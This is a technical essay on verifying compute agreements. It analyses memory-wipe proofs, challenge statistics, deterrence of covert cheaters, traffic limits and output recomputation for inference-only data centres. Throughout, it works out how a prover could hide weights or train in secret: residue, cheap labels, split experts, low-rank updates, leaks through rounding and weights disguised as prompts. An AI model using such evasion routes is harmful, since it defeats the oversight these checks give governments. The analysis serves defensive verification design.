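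Larger chunks make the test safer against fast hardware, but they require more hashing. A chunk of about a million labels takes 887 million hashes, 25 times as many as a chunk of 65,536. Ruling out a hidden terabyte would then take the same processor 17 minutes instead of 41 seconds, and ruling out 1 GB would take almost 12 days. If the fill is streamed from a secret key, the verifier can recompute any block directly and needs almost no hashing.

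### Unanswerable locations and freed bytes

The table treats the share of memory the prover frees as equal to the share of challenges it fails, but the two can differ for several reasons.

Lucky guesses hardly matter if the answers are long, since the chance of guessing a missing 32-byte label is about 1 in 10^77. But if the verifier asked for a single bit to save traffic, the prover would guess right half the time. And if it always asked for the first byte of a label, the prover could keep the first bytes and delete everything else. The verifier should therefore ask for the whole label, or for a keyed hash of it.

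A prover would do worse by trimming every label slightly than by dropping some labels entirely. Removing one bit from each 256-bit label frees 2 TB but makes half of all answers wrong, whereas dropping 2 TB of whole labels makes only 0.4% wrong.

Cleverer encodings might do slightly better than dropping whole labels, so the verifier needs a proof that covers them. For a streamed fill of m blocks with w bits each, Bursuc and colleagues prove that a prover that frees y bits fails on at least (y − m − w + 1) / w blocks, except for a negligible share of fills. Subtracting m allows the prover one bit per block, which comes to 2 TB in this rack with 32-byte blocks. If the prover hides less than that, the theorem guarantees only that at least one of the 16 trillion blocks is wrong.

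This gap comes from a rough step in the proof, which allows for 2^m patterns of failed blocks. A prover that fails on only 0.2% of the blocks has far fewer patterns to choose from. With the exact count of patterns, which appears earlier in the proof, ruling out 1 TB takes about 4% more challenges than in the table, and ruling out 1 GB takes about 8% more. The verifier could also keep the published theorem and use 4 KB blocks, which reduce the gap to 15 GB.

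If a cheater never guesses, the fraction of a seeded fill that it frees equals the fraction of possible challenges it would fail. If the cheater can use any strategy, the proof can't rule out hidden data in about 23% of this rack, or 115 TB, however many challenges the rack passes.

Challenges also cannot detect missing labels that take little computation to recompute, and samdorey's correction was meant to exclude such labels. If 0.1% of the stored labels were this easy to recompute, the prover could delete them and free 500 GB, enough for a trillion-parameter model.

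Finally, challenges cannot reach the residue. The complete limit is therefore

hidden data ≤ R + C + 3S/n

where R is the residue, C is the total size of the cheap labels and S is the amount of memory that the verifier samples. If each of 18 trays leaves 1 GiB unwiped, R is 19 GB, and after about 78,000 challenges the sampling term is smaller than that. If the prover can reach 30 TB of spare flash by rewriting the drives' firmware, the sampling term falls below R after only 50 challenges. Once that has happened, the verifier gains more by removing drives than by asking further questions.

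The formula also assumes that the verifier samples every kind of memory at the same rate per byte. If the SSDs get fewer challenges because they answer slowly, the prover will hide its data there.

### Many racks, many wipes

Cankaya stresses that the number of checks needed to put an upper limit on the share of violations does not grow with the size of the fleet. One of his examples uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show, without revealing the weights, that a declared model produced an output. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof succeeds, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules, despite checking only one request in 1.6 million.

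Bounding the share of forbidden requests works well because a few of them probably do little harm, but a single hidden copy of the weights is enough to do harm. Across a hundred racks with 50,000 TB of memory in total, 10,000 challenges still bound the missing share of memory at 0.03%, but that is 15 TB, more than a whole training state. To rule out 1 TB of hidden data in the entire fleet, the verifier needs about 150,000 challenges, or 1,500 per rack. This is enough whether the prover puts the terabyte in one rack or spreads it over all of them at 10 GB each.

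Wiping only some of the racks is a much weaker check than wiping all of them. If the verifier wipes 10 racks out of 100 and the prover keeps its hidden weights in one rack, the verifier has at most a 10% chance of catching them, however many challenges it sends. If the prover instead spreads the terabyte evenly across all 100 racks, 1,500 challenges in each of the ten wiped racks raise that chance to 26%. The verifier should therefore assume that the hidden data is concentrated.

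The prover must also not know in advance which racks will be tested. A 400 Gb/s link moves 500 GB in ten seconds, so a prover that learns which racks are next can empty them almost at once. Inspectors could cut the links to all the racks before drawing the sample, though this temporarily interrupts the whole fleet. They should draw each sample from all the racks, including those already wiped, because the prover could otherwise move its data into those. If each round tests a fresh random 10% of the racks, inspectors need 29 rounds for a 95% chance of testing the one rack that holds the weights.

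Repeated wipes do help if the same data has to survive all of them, as the saved state of a secret training run must. The chance of passing k wipes with n challenges each is (1 − f)^(nk), so ten wipes with 150 challenges each catch a permanently hidden terabyte as reliably as one wipe with 1,500. But if a prover cheats during only one wipe, only that wipe's challenges can catch it.

Repeating the wipe reduces only the chance that the prover passes by luck. Data in the residue survives every wipe, and a processor that is too fast for the timeout will be too fast every time.

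### Answers that fail by accident

An honest server will also fail some challenges, because packets arrive late and memory cells flip. If it fails one challenge in a million and the verifier sends 1.5 million, it has a 78% chance of failing at least once. A verifier that accepts no failures would then accuse most honest servers.

Suppose the verifier instead accepts up to t failures. A cheater can expect λ = n × f of them, and for small f the chance that it has t or fewer is

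e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λᵗ/t!)

Setting this to 5% gives λ = 3.0 for t = 0, which is the rule of three again, and a larger λ for larger t. The bound on f is λ/n.

| Failures accepted | λ | Still possible after 10,000 challenges | Challenges to rule out 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 150 GB | 1,500 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 237 GB | 2,400 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 388 GB | 3,900 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 526 GB | 5,300 |
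| 10 | 17.0 | 848 GB | 8,500 |

samdorey has published no measurements of the challenge phase, so the failure rate of an honest server is unknown. If it were 1 in 10,000, an honest prover would fail one challenge per wipe on average. Suppose inspectors wipe a hundred racks every month. Accepting three failures would lead to about 23 false alarms a year, while accepting five would lead to fewer than one. The price is that the prover could hide 526 GB instead of 388 GB.

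More challenges do not solve this if the number of accepted failures grows in proportion. A prover that may fail 0.1% of its challenges can drop nearly 500 GB, which is 0.1% of the fill. The bound falls from 848 GB after 10,000 challenges to 590 GB after 100,000 and 527 GB after a million, but never below 500 GB. The verifier also should not subtract the failures it expects from an honest machine, because a cheating prover may have made its own machine unusually reliable.

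Late packets are easier to deal with if each answer covers many locations. The verifier could name 1,000 locations at once and ask for a single keyed hash of their contents. Sampling 1.5 million locations then requires only 1,500 answers. If one answer in 10,000 arrives late, an honest prover has more than three failures in only about 2 of every 100,000 wipes, so the verifier can accept up to three. The prover could still hide about 2.6 GB, but that limit could not fall below 50 GB if the verifier asked about the same locations one by one.

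This method suits only racks that inspectors have unplugged, because the timeout must leave time for 1,000 reads, some of them from SSDs.

A memory fault flips one bit of a stored label, while a prover that has to invent a missing label gets about 128 of the 256 bits wrong. An answer with a single wrong bit is good evidence that the label was there. The verifier still should not accept all such answers, because a prover could use a Hamming code, a standard error-correcting code, to store 248 bits for each label and always return something within one bit of the correct value. This would save 8 bits in every 256, or 16 TB across the rack. Nearly all the prover's answers would then contain an error, however, so the verifier can accept single-bit errors as long as they stay rare. At a limit of 0.1% of answers, this trick frees only about 16 GB, compared with 500 GB if the same share of answers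 could be entirely wrong.

An error while the server is computing the fill does more damage, because every later label in the chunk that depends on the faulty one will also be wrong, and the answers will look invented.

### Provers that want to stay undetected

How much these probabilities matter depends on what the prover stands to lose. Cryptographers traditionally designed protocols either for participants who follow the rules but are curious, or for malicious ones who will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) added a type in between, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They consider this realistic in business, politics and diplomacy.

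Aumann and Lindell's definition includes a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1. If a strategy would let the adversary cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must detect the cheating with probability at least ε × p. Cheating can still succeed, and they assume that the adversary weighs the risk of being caught against the benefit.

Accepting some risk of undetected cheating makes protocols much more efficient. In one construction, a participant prepares several copies of an encrypted calculation, and the other side opens all but one to check them. Three copies are enough for ε = 1/2, and ten for about 9/10, if the participants also split each input bit into as many random shares as there are copies.

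In a wipe, ε is the chance of detection. Let G be the hidden model's value to the prover and L the prover's loss from exposure, not counting the model itself. If the prover also loses the model when caught, cheating is worthwhile only when (1 − ε) × G is greater than ε × L. At ε = 0.95, an L of about a nineteenth of G is enough to deter the prover. If the prover keeps the model even when caught, cheating is worthwhile whenever G is greater than ε × L, and deterrence requires an L 20 times as high.

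Aumann and Lindell make the same distinction. In the strictest version of their definition, an adversary that gets caught learns nothing, and they compare the weaker version to letting bank robbers keep the money. A verifier can get close to the strict version by keeping a rack disconnected after a failed wipe until it passes another wipe. By then the hidden data is gone, unless the prover has another copy or kept the data in the residue.

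Cankaya builds his whole system around this kind of adversary. Deterrence hardly matters for the challenges themselves, because a 50% chance of catching a hidden terabyte takes about 350 challenges and a 95% chance takes 1,500, a difference of around a second. It matters more when each check is disruptive, for example because it puts a rack out of service. A 10% chance of detection could be enough, but only if the prover's loss from exposure is more than nine times what the model is worth, even assuming that it loses the model. That seems a lot to rely on for frontier AI, and a state planning to leave the agreement anyway may not care about exposure.

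### Telling a fault from cheating

Cankaya notes that a failed hash check doesn't show whether the cause was an evasion attempt, a cosmic ray or a software error. A prover has less to fear from the checks if it can blame every failure on a malfunction, but false accusations will soon destroy the agreement if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

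He proposes testing the system in advance to find out how often false alarms occur and what causes them. The two sides should also agree on a series of investigative steps, each requiring more disclosure, that reliably establishes whether the cause was technical error or malice, though he doesn't specify the steps. The verifier should choose the test machines, because the prover has an incentive to make its machines look unreliable during the tests. A high normal failure rate gives the prover more room to cheat later.

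An obvious first step after a failed wipe is to repeat it with a new seed. Asking for the same label again would be useless, because the prover can recompute a whole chunk in about a second. Allowing one repeat without penalty raises a cheater's chance of passing with its data intact from 5% to nearly 10%. A more cautious cheater will delete the weights after the first failure, pass the second wipe honestly and blame a faulty cable. The verifier then has no proof of cheating, but the weights are still gone. Keeping a record of first failures would help, because the excuse becomes harder to believe if the prover repeatedly fails once and then passes.

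Proving a violation to other countries is a separate problem. In *Calling Out Cheaters*, Asharov and Orlandi observe that under the basic covert model, an honest party that detects cheating cannot prove it to a third party such as a judge. They extend the model so that the honest party also gets a certificate of the cheating that it can publish. The certificate reveals nothing about that party's private input, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent participant. They expect the fear of public exposure to deter cheating even if the chance of detection is small.

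A seeded wipe could provide similar evidence for wrong answers. If both sides sign the seed and the challenges, and the prover signs its answers, anyone can recompute a disputed label. Lateness is harder to prove, because a dishonest verifier could misreport its clock. A cheater would therefore answer late, or not at all, rather than sign a false answer. Cankaya's design already uses passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre, so that both sides see identical signals. The same splitters could also send every question and answer to a neutral state with its own clock, which could then confirm whether an answer was late.

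## Periodic wipes in data centres limited to inference

Several proposals would repeat the wipe at regular intervals, so that a data centre could serve approved models for years without being used to train new ones. The best known is Plan A, the main scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The project describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040.

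### The measures in Plan A

Plan A's verification supplement relies on a difference between training and inference (running a finished model). During training, copies of a model on different racks constantly exchange gradients, the corrections each copy calculates from its share of the data. During inference, each copy handles its own requests and exchanges little data with the others.

Racks usually have two networks. The backend carries gradients between racks, and the frontend carries prompts, answers and occasionally model files. Plan A would remove the backend cables and limit traffic on the frontend. The prover would also wipe each rack regularly and reload only approved weights, and the verifier would have a sample of the output recomputed to confirm that an approved model produced it.

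Removing the backend cables would not be enough by itself. One rough estimate puts a rack's frontend capacity at 1 TB a second, compared with 4 TB for the backend, so a prover could send the gradients over the frontend instead and lose at most three quarters of its training speed.

The measures do not have to stop training completely, because some chips will escape monitoring anyway. At the optimistic end of the project's range, 0.1% of the world's computing power stays hidden, and a thousandfold slowdown is enough to keep the monitored racks from contributing more to training than the hidden chips. If 1.5% stays hidden, a slowdown of about 66 times is enough. Further restrictions on the monitored racks beyond that point achieve little.

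### How low the traffic limit can go

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) calculate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would require each copy to send about 1.3 TB of gradients and receive the same amount at every step. If each step takes ten seconds, that is roughly 260 GB a second. A rack of 72 GPUs running the same model at 10,000 tokens a second per GPU needs only 1.4 MB a second.

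They also measured traffic between two servers with two A100 GPUs each. It averaged about 1 GB a second during training and 10 KB a second during inference. They propose a limit of 1 MB a second for this setup. Text, image and video generation stayed below the limit, with image generation peaking at about 700 KB a second, but loading a model exceeded it. Their monitor was a program running on the tested servers. A state could falsify its readings, so an agreement would need a separate device on the cable.

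*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests a stricter limit of 100 KB a second per rack. It starts from Google's 480 trillion tokens a month on hardware equivalent to about 3 million H100 GPUs. That is 16 billion tokens a month for a rack of 100 GPUs, or about 6,000 a second. The post mistakenly gives 12 billion a second, but its result of 20 KB a second is consistent with 6,000.

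That estimate counts only the text. Cankaya and colleagues note that chat services often wrap every output token in about 200 bytes of formatting. At 6,000 output tokens a second, the formatting comes to 1.2 MB a second, twelve times the limit. The prover would have to add the formatting outside the monitored boundary or send many tokens together. AI agents that watch a screen or control a robot also need incoming video, so a practical limit may have to be closer to 10 MB a second.

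### What a wipe adds to a traffic limit

A traffic limit alone only delays a patient prover. At 100 KB a second, 500 GB of undeclared weights take 58 days to enter a rack, but they can then stay there indefinitely. A weekly wipe would erase the partial copy long before the transfer finished.

If incoming traffic cannot exceed B bytes a second, the amount of earlier secret work that a rack can hold t seconds after a wipe is limited by

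carried-over data ≤ R + B × t

where R is the residue. The rack can produce new data by training on its own, but this also has to leave through the limited link before the next wipe if the prover wants to keep it.

At 10 MB a second, 864 GB can enter in a day. One update of a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter is 1 TB, which would take almost 28 hours to enter. Cutting the bandwidth limit to a tenth reduces B × t, the amount of data that can enter between wipes, as much as wiping ten times as often. It adds no downtime, as long as ordinary requests still fit within the limit.

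The limit also makes it possible to wipe racks one at a time. At 10 MB a second, moving 500 GB to another rack takes 14 hours instead of ten seconds. The verifier still has to disconnect a rack while testing it, but has fewer links to cut because the backend cables are gone.

Reloading 1 TB of approved weights under the limit would also take 28 hours, so the post proposes a separate fast channel for approved models. The verifier has to check everything that passes through this channel against the approved hashes, or a prover could use it to bring the secret weights back within seconds. A one-way link would stop the rack from sending anything out through the channel.

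### Training with little communication

Some training methods need far less traffic. In DiLoCo, each copy of the model trains alone for many steps, and the copies then share only the total change in their weights. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test with an 8-billion-parameter model, synchronising every 500 steps reduced the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. At 1 MB a second, sending 100 GB takes about 28 hours, while sending 10 TB takes about 116 days.

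Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, was trained with a related method called SparseLoCo. Its 20 copies shared updates every 30 steps, compressed to 1/146 of their size at 32 bits per parameter. The same compression would shrink a trillion-parameter model's updates to about 27 GB. If each step takes ten seconds, a rack trains for five minutes and then spends 46 minutes sending its update at 10 MB a second. Training is then about ten times slower than normal, far short of the target of a thousandfold slowdown.

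This calculation leaves out the time needed to receive the other copies' updates. If all 20 copies changed different weights, the combined update could be 20 times as large and take 15 hours to arrive. It is also uncertain how well the method works with the thousands of copies in a frontier training run. Even Covenant-72B has not been compared with the same model trained in the ordinary way.

A wipe makes the method slower because the rack loses all the changes since training began. Each update is small, but together they alter most of the weights, so the rack has to fetch up to 1 TB before it can continue. Weekly wipes increase the slowdown only from about 10 times to 12, but a wipe every two days increases it to about 25 times. With daily wipes, the rack never finishes fetching the weights.

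A prover could get around the daily wipe by storing the changes at 4 bits per parameter. The rack would then receive them in 14 hours, leaving 10 hours, enough for a slowdown of about 26 times. The verifier would need a lower limit or more frequent wipes to prevent this.

A prover could also let each rack train alone for the whole interval between wipes, then merge the results outside. The post cites work in which separate parts of a model trained for about 10,000 H100-hours before merging, which would take a rack of 100 GPUs about four days. The table shows how much of the interval remains for training if the rack must receive its weights at the start and send them out at the end. It excludes the time the wipe takes and assumes that the prover does not save the optimizer values.

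| Weights to move in and out | 10 MB/s, weekly wipe | 10 MB/s, daily wipe | 1 MB/s, daily wipe | 100 KB/s, daily wipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 67% | none | none | none |
| 100 GB | 97% | 77% | none | none |
| 3 GB | over 99% | 99% | 93% | 31% |

Limiting data transfer to 10 MB a second and wiping memory daily can block a trillion-parameter model while hardly affecting a model one tenth the size.

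### Secret training with approved racks as helpers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a prover that generates attempts on its declared racks and does the training in secret data centres, using 5% of its computing power. The declared racks never exchange gradients, so a limit that works against ordinary training may not stop this arrangement.

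The prover needs to send new weights to the declared racks as the model improves. The post suggests dividing a 100 GB model into 32 independent experts of about 3 GB, one for each rack. At 100 KB a second, each expert takes a little over eight hours to arrive. Models in reinforcement learning usually receive new weights every few minutes, but according to the post, a delay of several hours would probably do little harm.

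The post proposes wiping memory every few minutes to stop this. By its figures, a wipe every eight hours would be enough to prevent a 3 GB expert from arriving in time. Wiping every minute would stop experts larger than about 6 MB, but nobody is known to have divided a near-frontier model into pieces that small without losing performance. The shorter interval is therefore a safety margin against better algorithms, which the post warns AI systems doing AI research might find quickly.

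Low-rank updates are a more immediate problem. They change a large model through a much smaller set of numbers, often less than 1% of its size. A 10 GB update to an approved trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits could arrive in 17 minutes at 10 MB a second, so a prover could install it after every daily wipe. One of Plan A's writers has raised this concern about allowing fast incoming video, because a high limit on incoming data would let a small secret cluster keep sending updates to the monitored racks.

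### The working time lost

The share of working time lost is the length of a wipe divided by the interval between wipes. samdorey estimates that a wipe takes about 24 hours with the drives included and 43 minutes without them. The 43-minute figure is extrapolated to a GB200 tray from tests on an H200 server. The table also gives two estimates for sending random data to the HBM and DRAM of a GB300 rack.

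| Length of a wipe | Every 8 hours | Daily | Weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, with drives | impossible | no time left | 14% |
| 43 minutes, computed from a seed | 9% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 12 minutes, sent over one 400 Gb/s link | 2.5% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 90 seconds, sent over eight such links | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

In a cluster of 7,200 accelerators, daily 43-minute wipes lose as much computing time as leaving 215 accelerators permanently idle. Weekly 24-hour wipes lose as much as leaving more than a thousand idle. These figures do not include the challenges, the restart or the reload. If those together took ten minutes, the daily loss would rise from 3% to 3.7%. Each wipe also erases the server's key-value caches, so conversations in progress need some recomputation.

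Plan A's wipes are practical only if the drives are outside the racks, as the plan's writer has suggested. The writer also proposed reusing the backend connections to link each rack to a verifier's server, which would send random data and check that it comes back. At 4 TB a second, filling 37 TB would take about nine seconds, though the writer guesses that a wipe would take minutes. The verifier's server would have to be blocked from passing data between racks, because that would restore the network that Plan A removes.

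Even a 90-second wipe takes up 30% of the time if the prover repeats it every five minutes. Wiping every few minutes therefore requires something close to the nine-second fill, along with an equally fast restart and reload.

### The 99.99% threshold

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* calls wipes "maybe impractical" because they would have to erase more than 99.99% of a rack's memory. It considers a rack of 100 GPUs with 192 GB of HBM each, or 19.2 TB in total. A 1 GB model would take up about 0.005% of that, so a wipe would have to erase more than about 99.995% to rule it out. Erasing exactly 99.99% would leave 1.9 GB.

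The percentage depends on which memory the verifier counts. In a GB300 rack, 1 GB is 0.003% of the HBM and DRAM together and less than 0.0002% of the total including SSDs. A limit in gigabytes would be clearer, and it should depend on what the verifier wants to rule out. To rule out a single 500 GB model in the post's 19.2 TB rack, it would be enough to erase a little over 97% of the memory.

The difficulty is the amount of memory left unwiped, since sampling is quick. To rule out 1 GB of retained data in the GB300 rack's 37 TB of HBM and DRAM with 95% confidence, the verifier needs about 111,000 challenges, which take two minutes at one millisecond each. samdorey's target of less than 1 GiB unwiped per tray allows up to 19 GB per rack, equivalent to erasing 99.95%. To leave less than 1 GB per rack, each tray could keep only 56 MB unwiped, little more than a third of what the Raspberry Pi's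 stripped-down system left.

Whether the last gigabyte matters depends on the traffic limit. At 10 MB a second, a rack can receive 1 GB in 100 seconds, so erasing it achieves little. With daily wipes at that limit, 19 GB of residue adds only 2% to the 864 GB that can arrive anyway. But at 100 KB a second with wipes every five minutes, only 30 MB can arrive between wipes, and a 1 GB residue would hold more than 30 times as much. The threshold in the post therefore makes sense for the strict scheme the post proposes, but a scheme aimed at trillion-parameter training could tolerate more residue.

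The traffic limit also makes it harder to exploit small gaps in many racks. A hundred racks with 19 GB of residue each could together preserve a 1 TB model, but bringing the pieces together in one rack would take more than a day at 10 MB a second. Trays within a rack have fast connections, so the verifier still has to add up their gaps.

### Network taps in MIRI's design

Cankaya's design for MIRI relies mainly on recording and checking network traffic, and wipes are optional. Only monitored frontend links may cross a pod's boundary. Data can move freely inside the pod, so the prover can run large models across several servers without sending their intermediate results through a monitor.

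Network taps, the monitoring devices on these links, send the verifier only hashes of the traffic. The prover keeps the traffic and a list of what each part contains. The verifier selects parts of the traffic, and the prover enters them into the isolated auditing environment.

The environment has at least three independent sets of computers, trusted by the prover, the verifier and a third party. They rerun the declared work and release a verdict only if their results all match one another. Missing or altered data counts as a failure by the prover, while an output they cannot reproduce leads to an investigation because the cause might be technical.

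Exact repetition requires a record of the hardware, weights, software, division of work among processors and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes during normal inference, so the prover can log it as a single number. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* compares this with software that gives the same output for every batch size but processes about 20% less work. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, and says the simulator still needs optimising.

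Cankaya prefers taps, which observe data in motion, as the main verification method. Testing the data stored in memory usually needs equipment closer to the memory, which makes it more complex and expensive. He wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. If lost time counts towards that limit, a daily 43-minute wipe alone uses 3%. To stay within 1%, the prover could wipe each rack only once every three days, and that would leave no budget for other equipment.

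### Do verified outputs make wipes unnecessary?

The reader who estimated the 110 TB of unwiped memory also questioned the purpose of Plan A's wipes. If the verifier has confirmed that every bit leaving a rack came from an approved model, the reader argued, a hidden model on that rack would seem useless because it could not send out any results. Plan A's writer replied that wipes are an additional defence in case results escape through covert channels or small gaps in the checks.

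Such gaps are likely. If the recomputing server has 1% of the data centre's computing power and is a tenth as efficient, it can check about one output in a thousand. A prover could expect to send about a thousand false outputs before one was detected. At a million tokens per output and two bytes per token, these could carry 2 GB in total. The chance of detection would be high by then, but a state might take the risk for a valuable result.

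Rounding differences allow a slower leak. The post puts the unexplained share of output at 1% for current prototypes, which at 100 KB a second leaves 1 KB a second. This may be enough for reinforcement learning, because the secret training centre needs only the best few percent of attempts. Cutting the unexplained share below 0.01% would reduce the leak to less than 10 bytes a second. The post cites evidence that learning starts to suffer once developers keep fewer than one attempt in sixteen, so this reduction would probably stop the scheme.

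Other researchers are trying to measure and reduce these leaks. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues study how an attacker could hide stolen weights in a model's normal answers, and propose a way of checking the answers that provably limits the theft. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a check in which the prover must show that an approved computation predicts randomly selected outputs. The more accurate the prediction, the less hidden information the output can carry. If the computation could be repeated exactly, rounding errors would no longer excuse a mismatch, though this would not affect radio or power-line signals.

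Checking outputs also does little to control inputs. Cankaya and colleagues note that user inputs can contain almost anything, so a prover could disguise encrypted weights as prompts or images. Recomputation can confirm that the approved model answered those prompts correctly, but the rack may also have kept a copy of them to use as weights. The taps prevent the results of such hidden work from leaving undetected, but they do not directly prevent the work itself. Regular wipes limit how much smuggled data can accumulate.

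Wipes would also help if the prover later left the agreement. Without them, the prover could secretly train separate experts on different racks for months while every monitored output remained correct. It could then expel the inspectors, reconnect the racks and merge the results at full speed. Daily wipes would leave it with at most a day's local work, plus whatever had entered from outside or survived in the residue.

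The objection therefore holds for a system with perfect output checks and permanent monitoring, but nobody has demonstrated one at the scale of a data centre. Until someone does, wipes give some protection against mistakes in the other measures, provided the residue is small and the downtime acceptable.

### Limiting what stands behind each output

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 paper by Reuter and colleagues, proposes a way to rule out frontier training without making developers reveal confidential information. A workload is compartmentalized if the prover can divide it into separate computations, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computing. The paper argues that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot have it, even with algorithms designed to evade the test.

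The prover first commits to a fixed set of weights and inference code. It must then be able to reproduce any selected output from those files and a small input, within the computing limit. A million tokens of input take up about 2 MB. A training run on a trillion tokens would need a million times as much input, and modern pretraining uses 30 to 100 times as many tokens as that.

A prover could not reproduce a training run within the limits by dividing it into small batches that each satisfy the input limit. Every batch after the first also depends on the training state from the previous one, which is not in the fixed files. For a frontier model such as Kimi K3, this state takes up roughly 10 to 20 TB, millions of times the size of the permitted input.

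Wipes and compartmentalization both prevent a training run from keeping its state, but they require different evidence. A wipe removes the state from memory, so the verifier needs to know the machine's capacity and residue. Compartmentalization requires the prover to reproduce outputs without that state, whatever else the memory contains. It avoids wipe downtime and the need to fill the drives, but it requires reliable traffic records and a way to measure how much computing each output takes.

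Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* similarly divides the data centre into small pods but does not recompute outputs or analyse traffic. It limits the traffic per GPU and sends each request to a randomly chosen pod. Random routing makes it harder to divide a training run into stages, because a pod cannot direct its results to a particular pod. The design has less access to private data than a system that recomputes outputs, but provides no direct evidence of which model produced the outputs.

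Plan A describes a possible use for wipes alongside compartmentalization. A verifier that does not control the recomputing server may be unable to tell whether the fixed weights are on the approved list. A prover could train elsewhere, commit to a new set of weights every day and use the monitored racks to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Each output would still be reproducible from that day's files. Plan A suggests that wipes and traffic limits might prevent this if the verifier allows only approved weights through the fast reload channel and everything else has to enter over the slow link.
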